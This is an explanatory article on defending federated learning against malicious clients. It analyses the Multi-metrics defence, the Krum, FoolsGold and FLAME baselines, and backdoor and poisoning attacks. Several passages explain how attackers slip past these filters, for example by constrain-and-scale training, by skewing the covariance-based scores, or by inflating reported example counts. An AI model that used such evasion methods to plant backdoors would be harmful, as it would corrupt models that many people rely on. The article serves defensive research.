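# Detecting malicious clients in federated learning by scoring their updates with several metrics

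## How malicious clients attack federated learning, and why one metric is not enough

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay where they were produced, such as on phones or in hospitals and banks. The participants, called clients, train the model on their own data and send only their changes to the model to a central server, which coordinates the work. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm on which most later work builds. Its examples were phone keyboards and photo apps. People type passwords and private messages on their phones, and few people would want those on a company's server.

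Because the server cannot inspect the clients' private data, it cannot check whether a client trained honestly, and a malicious client can send back anything. One family of defences uses only the contributions. The server computes several metrics on each contribution and excludes the clients whose values look wrong.

### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends each of them the current global model, a long vector of parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ trains that model on its own data, usually for several passes, and arrives at a model $w_{t+1}^k$. Its contribution is the client update, the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. (Some papers call this a gradient, although it normally adds up many gradient steps.) The server then computes

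$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total over the selected clients. A client with 600 examples counts twice as much as a client with 300.

The server cannot verify $n_k$, so a malicious client can gain weight by inflating it. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) and *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) therefore give every client in a round the same weight. Equal weights do not make averaging safe. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that under any fixed weighted sum, a single malicious client can force the result to be any vector it chooses. In their proof, a client that knows the other updates sends a vector that cancels them and puts its own target in their place.

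In this basic setting, the server has each client's full update and knows which client sent it, but it does not have the training data or a record of how the client trained. It also does not normally have examples of the inputs an attacker is targeting, so it cannot test for the attack directly.

Even the updates can give away private data. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that a model for predicting the next word often has parameters tied to single words. The non-zero entries of an update then reveal which words the user typed. Their remedy, secure aggregation, hides individual updates from the server. Each pair of clients agrees on random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum, and FedAvg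 needs only the sum. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a large system in which the protocol is optional and limited to groups of a few hundred users, because the server's workload grows with the square of the group size.

Secure aggregation conflicts with metric-based detection because a server that learns only the sum of the updates cannot score them individually. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) concludes that cryptographic aggregation makes it impossible to detect malicious clients with the countermeasures it tested. Some special constructions try to get around this. *FedGT* (2023) aims to identify malicious clients without access to their individual models. In *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (2022), Nguyen and Thai have clients prove cryptographically that their updates pass a check. A version of FLAME splits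 each update into hidden shares for two servers, which run the defence on those shares and must not collude. But robust aggregation methods typically assume raw or lightly processed updates, as *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes, so an operator who wants to use them unmodified has to give up ordinary secure aggregation.

### What attackers want and what they control

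An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack makes the model give an output chosen by the attacker on certain inputs, such as images with a small pixel pattern (the trigger), while it behaves normally on all others. Backdoors are harder to notice because they barely change accuracy on ordinary test data.

Attacks also differ in method. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples, for instance by relabelling pictures of 30 km/h signs as 80 km/h, and then trains as usual. Model poisoning, which can serve either goal, covers any manipulation of the training process or the finished update, such as changing the loss function or rescaling the update.

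Malicious clients can attack federated learning simply by training on mislabeled data. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a digit classifier across ten honest clients, each holding images of a different digit, and added malicious clients that held 1s labeled as 7s. With one malicious client, the final model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, this rose to 96.2%, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two attackers were enough because only one of the ten honest clients held any 1s.

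The defence papers mostly share a threat model. The attacker fully controls fewer than half of the clients, including their data and training code, and knows which defence the server runs, but cannot tamper with the server or the honest clients. The defences need an honest majority because a server without trusted data of its own can only judge a client by comparing it with the other clients. Honest clients must be the majority in each round, not only in the population as a whole. If 40% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, malicious clients will outnumber honest ones in about one round in six.

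### Three metrics and the traces that attacks leave

Most of the metrics in this field build on three quantities. The Euclidean length of an update is $\|\Delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \Delta_j^2}$, its straight-line size. The Manhattan length, $\|\Delta\|_1 = \sum_j |\Delta_j|$, adds up the absolute change in every parameter. Cosine similarity measures direction and ignores size:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}$$

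Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value. Some papers use two clients' updates as $a$ and $b$, while others use whole models. The choice matters because a client's model is usually the old global model plus a small change, so the angle between the two models tends to be tiny.

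An attacker who fixes either the Euclidean or the Manhattan length of an update has not fixed the other. For example, the updates (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have Euclidean length 5, but their Manhattan lengths are 7 and 5. For a given Euclidean length, the Manhattan length is larger when the change is spread over many parameters, by a factor of up to the square root of their number. In a network with 2.7 million parameters, a size that FLAME's tests include, that factor can exceed 1,600.

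Five attacks recur in tests of these defences, and each leaves a different trace.

In a model replacement attack, the malicious client trains a backdoored model and then scales up its update so that the backdoor survives averaging with the honest updates. This scaling makes the update's norm conspicuously large.

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits the trigger into fragments and gives each malicious client one fragment to train on, so no single update carries the whole trigger. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (2023), describe the resulting updates as closer to honest ones, while Nguyen and colleagues use DBA as their example of an attack whose updates have an ordinary length but a large angular deviation. Both descriptions can be right, because the angle also depends on how much poisoned data each client uses and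 how long it trains.

In the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, the attacker trains the backdoor but keeps the model within a fixed distance of the global one so that the update's Euclidean length looks normal. Any remaining trace is in the update's direction or in how the change is spread across the parameters.

Edge-case PGD also takes its poisoned examples from the tail of the data distribution. Honest clients rarely hold such inputs, so their training does little to overwrite the backdoor. Huang and colleagues treat it as the stealthiest attack in their tests.

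Sign flipping is a crude but potentially harmful untargeted attack in which the client sends the negative of its honest update. This reverses the update's direction but leaves its length unchanged, so a length check cannot detect it, while a cosine check gives a clear signal. In the experiments of *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), Krum, a well-known distance-based defence, did no better under sign flipping than plain averaging. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021), which introduced the SignGuard defence, reports that adding a cosine or distance feature to sign statistics helped against this attack.

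### How to tell whether a defence works

Researchers report up to four measures. Backdoor accuracy, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share of backdoor test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Krauß and Dmitrienko count an attack as successful when it exceeds 60%. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test data. The true positive rate is the share of malicious updates that the defence flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest updates that it flags.

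Many comparisons give only the first two, and these can hide a bad filter. Take a round with ten clients, two of them malicious, and two imaginary filters:

| | Filter A flags | Filter A keeps | Filter B flags | Filter B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients (2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Honest clients (8) | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Both filters have a true positive rate of 100%, so they keep every malicious update out of the average and backdoor accuracy will be low for both. But filter A has a false positive rate of 0%, while filter B's is 50%. Main-task accuracy may also be similar for both if the four honest clients that filter B kept have data similar to that of the four it rejected. It will fall under filter B if the rejected clients were the only ones with a certain kind of data, and those are the clients whose updates are most likely to look unusual.

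*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its defence kept false positive rates below 10%, while the nearest baseline of comparable effectiveness wrongly flagged 31–32% of honest clients.

### Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME

Three older defences serve as baselines in much of the later work. Each is based on a different assumption about what a malicious update looks like.

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, uses Euclidean distance. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, it gives each update $V_i$ the score

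$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|V_i - V_j\|_2^2$$

where $N(i)$ holds the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$. The server then uses the single update with the lowest score and discards the rest. (Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.) The restriction to close neighbours matters. If the score took in all distances, some colluders could send extreme vectors to drag the centre of the whole group away, and another could place its update right at the new centre.

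The guarantee for Krum requires $2f+2 < n$, so it covers at most three malicious clients out of ten. It also requires honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution, with a spread that is small relative to the true gradient, so it fails when honest updates are scattered. With ten clients and $f=3$, Krum scores each update by its distance to its five nearest neighbours. If three malicious updates are nearly identical, each has two neighbours at almost no distance and needs only three honest ones, whereas an honest client with scattered peers has no neighbours that close. Fung and colleagues found that Multi-Krum likewise removed honest clients when honest updates varied more than malicious ones.

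Attackers can also avoid detection by keeping their updates close to the honest ones. The result can be worse than having no defence, because Krum then uses the attacker's update instead of the average. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with an attack called constrain-and-scale, which adds a term to the attacker's training objective that penalises unusual-looking updates. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy was 81.9% without a defence and 100% with Krum, while main-task accuracy fell from 89.8% to 56.7%. They were testing Krum as a competitor to their own method, but the reason it fails is clear.

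FoolsGold, by Fung and colleagues, does almost the opposite and treats too much similarity as the warning sign. It assumes that colluding clients share a goal, so their updates resemble each other more than those of honest clients with different data. The server adds up each client's updates over the rounds into a history $H_i$ and finds the highest cosine similarity between that history and any other client's. It then sets the client's weight to about $1 - \max_j \cos(H_i, H_j)$. Further steps reduce the penalty on honest clients that resemble an attacker by accident and push the weights towards 0 or 1.

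FoolsGold does not need most clients to be honest. In one test, an attack failed even though 990 of the 1,000 clients were malicious. FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, because there were no other attackers with similar updates. Fung and colleagues recommend pairing it with a method such as Multi-Krum, which is a small step towards using several metrics. Colluders can also make their updates artificially different from each other, and FoolsGold may penalise honest clients whose data are similar.

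The evidence on that last risk is mixed. Fung and colleagues varied the overlap between clients' data, and the attack rate stayed below 1% throughout. Nguyen and colleagues tested FoolsGold against the constrain-and-scale attack and measured a backdoor accuracy of 0% on Reddit text but 100% on CIFAR-10. The two studies' results probably differ because the attackers in the overlap test only relabelled their data, while constrain-and-scale shapes the update itself.

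FLAME first filters clients by the direction of their models, then uses clipping and noise to limit the effect of any malicious clients the filter misses. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients' models and groups them with HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm. It accepts only a cluster that contains more than half of the clients and drops the rest. It then takes the median Euclidean length of all updates, including the rejected ones, and shrinks any longer update to that length. Finally, it averages the accepted updates and adds random noise in proportion to the same median.

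FLAME needs far less noise because it clusters and clips the updates first. In a test on network traffic with 40 malicious clients out of 100, removing the backdoor with noise alone took so much noise that main-task accuracy fell to 54.2%. After clustering and clipping, a tenth of that noise removed the backdoor, and main-task accuracy was 100%.

FLAME's filter assumes that harmful updates point away from a dense honest majority. If more than 50% of clients are malicious, their updates form the dense group and FLAME fails. An attacker with a smaller share of clients can still target the clustering. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 200 clients, including 80 malicious ones whose updates filled the gap between the honest and malicious groups. Backdoor accuracy was 100% with the filter alone. Adding clipping and noise reduced it to 0%, with main-task accuracy at 100%.

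That is a perfect score on the usual two measures, but the filter misclassified most of the clients. The FLAME paper reports a true positive rate of 5.68% here, which it defines as the share of flagged clients that are malicious (usually called precision). The published figures imply that the filter caught about 5 of the 80 malicious clients and removed about 82 of the 120 honest ones, a false positive rate of nearly 70%. It was the noise that stopped the attack. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this was possible because a malicious update that stays close to the honest ones also has less effect.

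### When honest clients look like outliers

All three defences depend on how honest updates are distributed, which depends on the clients' data. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if every client's examples are effectively a random sample from one common pool. Data in federated learning are almost never IID, since a phone holds one person's messages and a hospital holds its own patients' records. McMahan and colleagues included non-IID data in their original definition of the problem.

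*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates several ways in which clients can differ. A specialist hospital has an unusual mix of labels. People write the same digit differently, so features can differ even when the labels match. A large bank has more records than a small one. Most experiments simulate differences in the label mix with a Dirichlet distribution. For each class, the experimenter draws random shares that determine how much of the class each client gets. The Dirichlet parameter, usually written $\alpha$, controls how uneven the shares are. When $\alpha$ is large, every client gets a similar mix, and when it is small, a few clients hold most of a class.

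An honest client whose data is unevenly spread across classes can produce an unusual update. If it holds only pictures of trucks, training pushes the model towards answering "truck", and the update points in a direction that few others share. The update may also be unusually long, because the global model fits that client's data badly. A server that measures only lengths and angles has trouble telling this client from an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which each honest client holds a single class. An honest client then trains the model to give all its examples one label, and so does a malicious client with mislabelled edge cases.

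Non-IID data hurts some defences and helps others. According to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), similarity-based detection assumes that honest updates typically align with some reference model or pattern. Non-IID data weakens that alignment. FoolsGold, however, benefits from varied honest clients. In the constrain-and-scale tests, it stopped the backdoor on Reddit, where every client is a different user, but failed on the evenly split CIFAR-10. Adaptive Federated Averaging, another similarity-based filter, did the reverse. If the server cannot inspect the clients' data, its operator does not know whether that data is evenly split or varies by client.

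The kind of non-IID data in an experiment therefore matters as much as whether the data are non-IID at all. Krauß and Dmitrienko observe that many evaluations give every client similarly unbalanced data, so all honest updates lie at a similar distance from the global model. In the harder and more realistic case, which they call inter-client non-IID, the imbalance varies from client to client. Their claim that no earlier defence had been tested on such data seems too strong, since the FoolsGold tests gave each honest client a different class, but they are still right to warn about easy test conditions.

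### The case for several metrics

Newer attacks target these assumptions. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attackers who craft updates that look statistically or geometrically plausible but still bias the average. An attacker can fairly easily make an update look plausible on one metric, as PGD shows for Euclidean length. Making it look plausible on several metrics at once while still planting a working backdoor is harder, although Krauß and Dmitrienko stress that attackers can still try.

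Huang and colleagues offer some direct evidence that attackers who looked normal on one metric still stood out on another. They recorded which of three metrics (Euclidean length, Manhattan length and cosine similarity) contributed most to their defence's score in each round. Manhattan length never contributed most under model replacement, and Euclidean length never did under PGD or edge-case PGD.

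Using more metrics also makes it more likely that an honest client will be flagged by mistake. If six independent tests each wrongly flagged 5% of honest clients, and one flag were enough for exclusion, the server would exclude about 26% of its honest clients in every round. The success of a defence with several metrics therefore depends on how it combines them.

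## How the Multi-metrics Adaptive Defense scores an update

The Multi-metrics Adaptive Defense, or Multi-metrics for short, combines three metrics into one score per client, which Huang and colleagues call the client's divergence. In each round, the server measures how far each client's update is from the others on each metric. It combines the three results with weights computed from that round's clients, then removes the fixed share of clients with the highest divergence and averages the remaining updates. The server needs no test data and keeps no record of earlier rounds.

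### The algorithm step by step

The server starts with the global model $w_0$, the $K$ models $w_1,\dots,w_K$ that the clients sent back, and the number of training examples $n_i$ that each client reports. The operator has already chosen the fraction $p$ of clients to keep and a global learning rate $\eta$ that scales the server's step.

For each client the server first computes three metrics:

$$a_i = \|w_i - w_0\|_1, \qquad b_i = \|w_i - w_0\|_2, \qquad c_i = \frac{w_0\cdot w_i}{\|w_0\|_2\,\|w_i\|_2}$$

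The first two metrics are the Manhattan and Euclidean lengths of the client's update. The third is the cosine similarity between two whole models, $w_0$ and the one the client returned. The server then handles three numbers per client instead of millions, so the method takes little compute. Multi-metrics goes through each model once, whereas Krum has to compare full updates pair by pair.

Next, the server compares each client with all the others on each metric and adds up the absolute differences:

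$$x'_i = \Big(\sum_{j\neq i}|a_i-a_j|,\ \ \sum_{j\neq i}|b_i-b_j|,\ \ \sum_{j\neq i}|c_i-c_j|\Big)$$

Suppose five clients send updates with Euclidean lengths 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.1 and 3.0. The first client differs from the others by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 2.0, so its difference sum is 2.4. The next three have sums of 2.1, 2.2 and 2.1, and the last has 7.6. A client in the middle of the group always has the smallest sum, and a client far from the middle has a large one. The sum does not show which side of the group the client is on, or which of the other clients it differs from.

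The server then computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the $K$ vectors $x'_i$. This is a three-by-three table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each difference sum across the clients, and the other entries measure how strongly two of the sums rise and fall together. Each client's divergence is

$$\delta_i = \sqrt{x_i'^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,x'_i}$$

Inverting a three-by-three covariance matrix takes at least four clients, so Huang and colleagues require $K > 3$.

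Finally, the server removes the $K(1-p)$ clients with the highest divergence. It applies federated averaging to the remaining set $B$:

$$w^* = w_0 + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{i\in B} n_i\,(w_i-w_0)}{\sum_{i\in B} n_i}$$

### Two contradictions in the description

Anyone who implements the method from the paper has to settle two points on which its text and its pseudocode disagree.

The pseudocode and the running text contradict each other on what a high score means. In the pseudocode, the server removes the clients with high $\delta$, but in the text, Huang and colleagues write that it aggregates the updates with high scores, because "a higher score indicates that the gradient is less divergent among all". They repeat this on their project page. The formula supports the pseudocode, because doubling all of a client's difference sums also doubles its $\delta$. A server that followed the text would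 keep the outliers, starting with the client with length 3.0 in the five-client example.

The paper is also inconsistent about which model $w_0$ is. In the pseudocode it is the latest global model, but the text defines it as the global model "before federated training", and a figure caption calls it the initial global model. If $w_0$ were the model from before the first round, the metrics would compare each client's model with that starting point instead of the latest global model. Suppose the global model has moved a distance of 10 since training began, and a client's update has length 1 and points at a right angle to that movement. The client's model is then $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$ from the starting point, and doubling the length of the update would increase that distance only to $\sqrt{104} \approx 10.20$. The averaging step shows that $w_0$ is the latest global model, because it adds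 the clients' changes to $w_0$ and would not give FedAvg otherwise.

### What the covariance matrix does

Simply adding the three metrics would not work because their scales differ. The Manhattan length can be more than a thousand times the Euclidean length, while cosine similarity never exceeds 1, so the Manhattan length would make up almost all of the sum. Huang and colleagues reject dividing each metric by its largest value in the round because the metrics are correlated. A long update is usually large in both Manhattan and Euclidean length, so adding the two would count the same information twice.

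Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ deals with both problems. Statisticians call this whitening: it rescales the data so that every independent direction has the same variance. An example with two metrics shows the effect. Suppose both difference sums have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Then

$$\delta^2 = \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2}{0.19}$$

A client at (2, 2) scores about 2.05, while a client at (2, 0) scores about 4.59. Without whitening, the client at (2, 2) would score higher because it lies further from zero.

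This happens because the two sums have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Their variance is 1.9 along the line where they are equal and only 0.1 at a right angle to it. The client at (2, 2) is extreme but lies on that line, whereas the client at (2, 0) lies off it. Whitening magnifies the distance from the line because the clients' values vary little in that direction.

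This helps against PGD attacks, whose updates can have an ordinary Euclidean length but an unusual Manhattan length. The server recomputes $\Sigma$ every round, so the weight of each metric depends on that round's clients. Huang and colleagues call this dynamic weighting and intend it to adapt the defence to different attacks and to non-IID data.

However, whitening can give a client a lower score when it is unusual on more metrics. In the example, the clients at (2, 1.8) and (2, 0) are equally unusual on the first metric. The client at (2, 1.8) is also unusual on the second, yet it scores exactly 2.0, less than half the other client's score. An adaptive attacker that cannot avoid standing out on one metric could therefore lower its score by deviating on another. An honest client that is unusual on only one metric gets a higher score because it is ordinary on the rest.

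### Measuring from zero

The formula resembles the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a point is given the covariance of its group, but Multi-metrics measures from zero instead of from the group's mean. This is defensible because the inputs are already sums of differences between a client and the others, so lower values mean closer agreement. Measuring from the mean would penalise also those clients that are closer to the rest than average.

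### An attacker helps to set its own score

The server computes $\Sigma$ from all the clients in the round, including the malicious ones. An invented round with two metrics and five clients shows how much this can matter. The Manhattan length of every honest update is ten times its Euclidean length. The malicious client has kept its update's Euclidean length at 1.2, in the middle of the group, but the update's Manhattan length is 16.

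| Client | Manhattan length | Euclidean length | Difference sums | Score | Score if $\Sigma$ came from honest clients only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | 13 and 0.9 | 5.64 | 8.10 |
| B | 11 | 1.1 | 10 and 0.6 | 4.11 | 6.40 |
| C | 12 | 1.2 | 9 and 0.5 | 3.61 | 5.84 |
| D | 14 | 1.4 | 11 and 1.1 | 5.72 | 6.47 |
| Malicious | 16 | 1.2 | 17 and 0.5 | 5.93 | 12.17 |

The malicious client still has the highest score, but only just. The honest client D, whose one peculiarity is a somewhat longer update, comes within 4% of it. If the server could compute $\Sigma$ from the honest clients alone, the attacker would score 50% more than anyone else. Among the four honest clients the two difference sums have a correlation of 0.69, so a client with one large sum and one small sum stands out. With the attacker included, the correlation is −0.12, and there is hardly any pattern left to break.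 (The same round also shows why measuring from zero makes sense. Measured from the mean, client C, which is the most ordinary of all, would score 1.33 and client A only 0.78.)

A larger round dilutes the influence of a single attacker, but the standard setting in this field is only about ten clients per round. Ten clients give a rough estimate of a covariance matrix, so how heavily the server penalises a broken pattern depends largely on chance. If two normally distributed quantities have a true correlation of 0.9, the correlation in a sample of ten will fall between about 0.62 and 0.98 in 95% of cases. With the variances held at 1, the score of the client at (2, 0) would then range from about 2.6 to 9.3, while the score of the client at (2, 2) would stay close to 2.

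A more extreme update increases the attacker's difference sums, but it also increases the variance by which the server divides them. As a result, with the usual sample covariance, no two scores in a round of $K$ clients can differ by more than $\sqrt{2(K-1)}$, which is about 4.2 for ten clients. The overview figure by Huang and colleagues shows four clients with scores of 11.9, 13.2, 10.5 and 39.7. The formula cannot produce a gap as wide as the one between 10.5 and 39.7 even with 400 clients, so these numbers are presumably illustrative. The limit doesn't harm the ranking, but it makes the size of a score a poor guide to how extreme an attack is.

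### Several attackers and one unusual client

Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients, although they describe their defence as free of predefined assumptions about the attack or the data. The defence needs this limit because it relies on difference sums. Suppose there are ten clients, and on some metric all the honest clients have one value and all the attackers have another. A single attacker differs from nine clients and each honest client differs from one, so the attacker's sum is nine times as large. With four attackers, each attacker differs from six clients and each honest client from four, so an attacker's sum is only 1.5 times as large. With five attackers, every client has the same sum, and with six, the honest clients have the larger sums and become the outliers.

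Colluding attackers also inflate the variance on the metric where they stand out, which lowers the weight of that metric. Suppose that in a round of ten clients, four attackers share an unusual value on one metric, one honest client has an unusual value on another, and all other values are identical. The formula gives the four attackers and the unusual honest client the same score, 6.16, and gives the other five honest clients 4.16. Whitening cancels the size of both gaps, so the scores would be the same even if the honest client were only slightly unusual and the attackers extremely so. Real updates vary more, so the tie would rarely be exact. Still, the honest client in this example is like the specialist hospital with an unusual mix of patients, and the score alone cannot separate it from the attackers.

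### What the three metrics leave out

The cosine similarity in Multi-metrics compares a client's model with the global model. Once the Euclidean length of the client's update is known, the cosine similarity adds only how far the update points along the global model. None of the three metrics compares the direction of one client's update with that of another.

Suppose a global model has three parameters, (10, 0, 0), and three clients send the updates (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first two updates are opposites, and the third is at a right angle to both. All three have Manhattan and Euclidean lengths of 1, and adding any of them to the global model gives a client model with a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the global model, so they get identical scores.

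This gap matters for sign flipping, which a cosine between two updates exposes. The cosine in Multi-metrics, however, changes only to the extent that the update points along or against the global model. Huang and colleagues designed their method for backdoors and did not present it as a defence against untargeted attacks. But a backdoor update can also have an unusual direction while its values on all three metrics are ordinary, especially if an adaptive attacker aims for this.

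### The cost of keeping a fixed fraction

Multi-metrics always keeps the fraction $p$ of clients with the lowest scores, however many attackers the round contains. It has no threshold above which a client counts as malicious. Because the fraction is fixed, it is possible to calculate the best result that any ranking could achieve. The table shows this result for ten clients per round and a perfect score, which is one that gives every attacker a higher score than every honest client.

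| Fraction kept | Clients dropped | Honest clients dropped, no attacker | Honest clients dropped, one attacker | Honest clients dropped, four attackers | Attackers kept, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 3 |

Keeping a fraction $p = 0.3$ of the clients worked best in the defence's own published tests. With one attacker among ten clients, the server then drops at least six of the nine honest clients, a false positive rate of 67%. If it keeps the attacker, it drops seven honest clients. In a round without an attack, the rate is 70%. A larger $p$ drops fewer honest clients but leaves attackers in the average when there are several of them. To choose $p$ well, the operator would need to know the number of attackers, which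 can change from round to round.

The server drops the clients that look least like the others. A client's data change little between rounds, so the server may drop a client with rare data almost every time it selects that client. A high false positive rate would matter less if the server dropped honest clients at random, because the remaining ones would still represent the population over many rounds.

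Keeping few clients also gives an attacker who gets past the filter more influence over the average. The attacker is one of three participants when $p = 0.3$, compared with one of ten under plain averaging. Inflating its example count increases that influence further. If two honest clients have 500 examples each and the attacker claims 10,000, the attacker's update makes up 91% of the average, compared with a third under equal weights.

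### The argument for Manhattan distance

Cosine similarity and Euclidean length were already common in this field. Manhattan length is the new metric in Multi-metrics, and Huang and colleagues support it with a mathematical argument and experiments. They argue that Euclidean distance becomes less useful for telling vectors apart when there are many dimensions, and that Manhattan distance works better. A neural network's update has one dimension per parameter, so the point would matter a great deal if it were right.

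Their first step is a theorem that Beyer and colleagues published in 1999. Take a number of random points in $d$ dimensions, and let $D_{\max}$ and $D_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest of their distances from the origin. (Here the origin stands for the global model, and a point's distance from it for the length of an update.) The relative contrast is

$$\frac{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}{D_{\min}}$$

By the theorem, if the variance of the points' distances, each divided by the mean distance, goes to zero as $d$ grows, so does the relative contrast. The nearest and farthest points then end up at almost the same distance. This is one form of the curse of dimensionality.

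The second step is a lemma from Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*. It concerns the absolute gap, $D_{\max}-D_{\min}$, for the family of distances

$$\|x\|_k = \Big(\sum_j |x_j|^k\Big)^{1/k}$$

where $k=1$ gives Manhattan distance and $k=2$ Euclidean distance. The expected gap grows in proportion to $d^{1/k-1/2}$. For Manhattan distance this is $\sqrt{d}$. For Euclidean distance it is $d^0$, so the gap approaches a constant.

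Huang and colleagues then divide one result by the other. They state in their proposition that the Manhattan gap grows faster than the Euclidean gap by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, and they conclude that Manhattan distance can discriminate better in high dimensions.

### Why the argument does not work

The theorem is about the gap relative to the distances themselves, while the proposition is about the absolute gap. Manhattan distance has a larger gap than Euclidean distance, but Hinneburg and colleagues point out that the distances are also larger by the same factor of $\sqrt{d}$. For Manhattan distance, the gap grows as $\sqrt{d}$ and the nearest distance as $d$. For Euclidean distance, the gap stays constant and the nearest distance grows as $\sqrt{d}$. The ratio of the gap to the nearest distance shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$ in both cases.

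The numbers are easy to work out for points whose coordinates are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the table, spread means the standard deviation of a point's distance from the origin.

| Dimensions | Manhattan: mean distance | Spread | Spread / mean | Euclidean: mean distance | Spread | Spread / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2.9 | 5.8% | 5.8 | 0.26 | 4.5% |
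| 10,000 | 5,000 | 29 | 0.58% | 58 | 0.26 | 0.45% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 289 | 0.058% | 577 | 0.26 | 0.045% |

The spread of the Manhattan distances grows a hundredfold between the first row and the last, as the proposition implies. But relative to the mean, both spreads shrink a hundredfold. Manhattan distance's advantage stays at about 29% as the number of dimensions grows.

The absolute gap is an especially poor criterion for this defence because the whitening step removes it. Any contribution Manhattan length makes to Multi-metrics therefore cannot come from its larger values. If the server multiplied every Manhattan length by 1,000, the corresponding difference sums would grow by the same factor and $\Sigma$ would adjust to match, leaving every score unchanged.

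### What the wider literature supports

The strongest support for Manhattan distance comes from Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*. They proved that for two uniformly distributed points, the relative contrast multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$ approaches

$$C\sqrt{\frac{1}{2k+1}}$$

where $C$ is the same constant for every $k$. A smaller $k$ therefore gives more contrast, and the ratio between Manhattan and Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{5/3} \approx 1.29$, the same 29% as in the table. They also drew ten random points 1,000 times and counted how often Manhattan distance had the higher relative contrast. It did so in 85.0% of the trials in two dimensions and in 98.2% in a hundred. From this they recommended Manhattan over Euclidean distance for data with many dimensions, and values of $k$ below 1 over both.

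So Manhattan distance reliably has an edge in relative contrast, but the edge is a constant factor and does not stop the contrast from vanishing. Aggarwal and colleagues state that contrast falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$ for all these distances, but argue that the constant can still matter at the dimensions common in data mining. Their simulations and plots covered up to 200 dimensions, while a small neural network has millions.

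Higher contrast also does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality*, tested this on 37 classification tasks from 25 public databases, with between 4 and 5,000 attributes. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the majority label among its 11 closest cases, so its performance depends heavily on the choice of distance. They compared eight distances, with $k$ from 0.01 to infinity. The distance with $k=0.01$ had the highest contrast but was among the worst classifiers. In the overall test, $k=0.5$, Manhattan and Euclidean distance did not differ significantly under any of nine combinations of data preparation and quality measure.

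The title of Mirkes and colleagues' paper slightly overstates their results, at least for Manhattan distance. Manhattan distance had the best average rank in six of the nine combinations. When they compared it with Euclidean distance alone, the difference was significant at the 5% level in seven of the nine, although they did not correct for the number of tests. This evidence makes a small advantage for Manhattan distance plausible, but not one that grows with the number of dimensions.

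Later theory supports this. In *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025) proved that for a broad class of distributions with independent coordinates, distances concentrate around their expected value at an exponential rate, whatever the value of $k$. They also found distributions for which a very small $k$ prevents this, and showed that such exceptions exist arbitrarily close to many ordinary distributions. These exceptions require $k$ to approach zero, so they give no reason to prefer $k=1$ to $k=2$.

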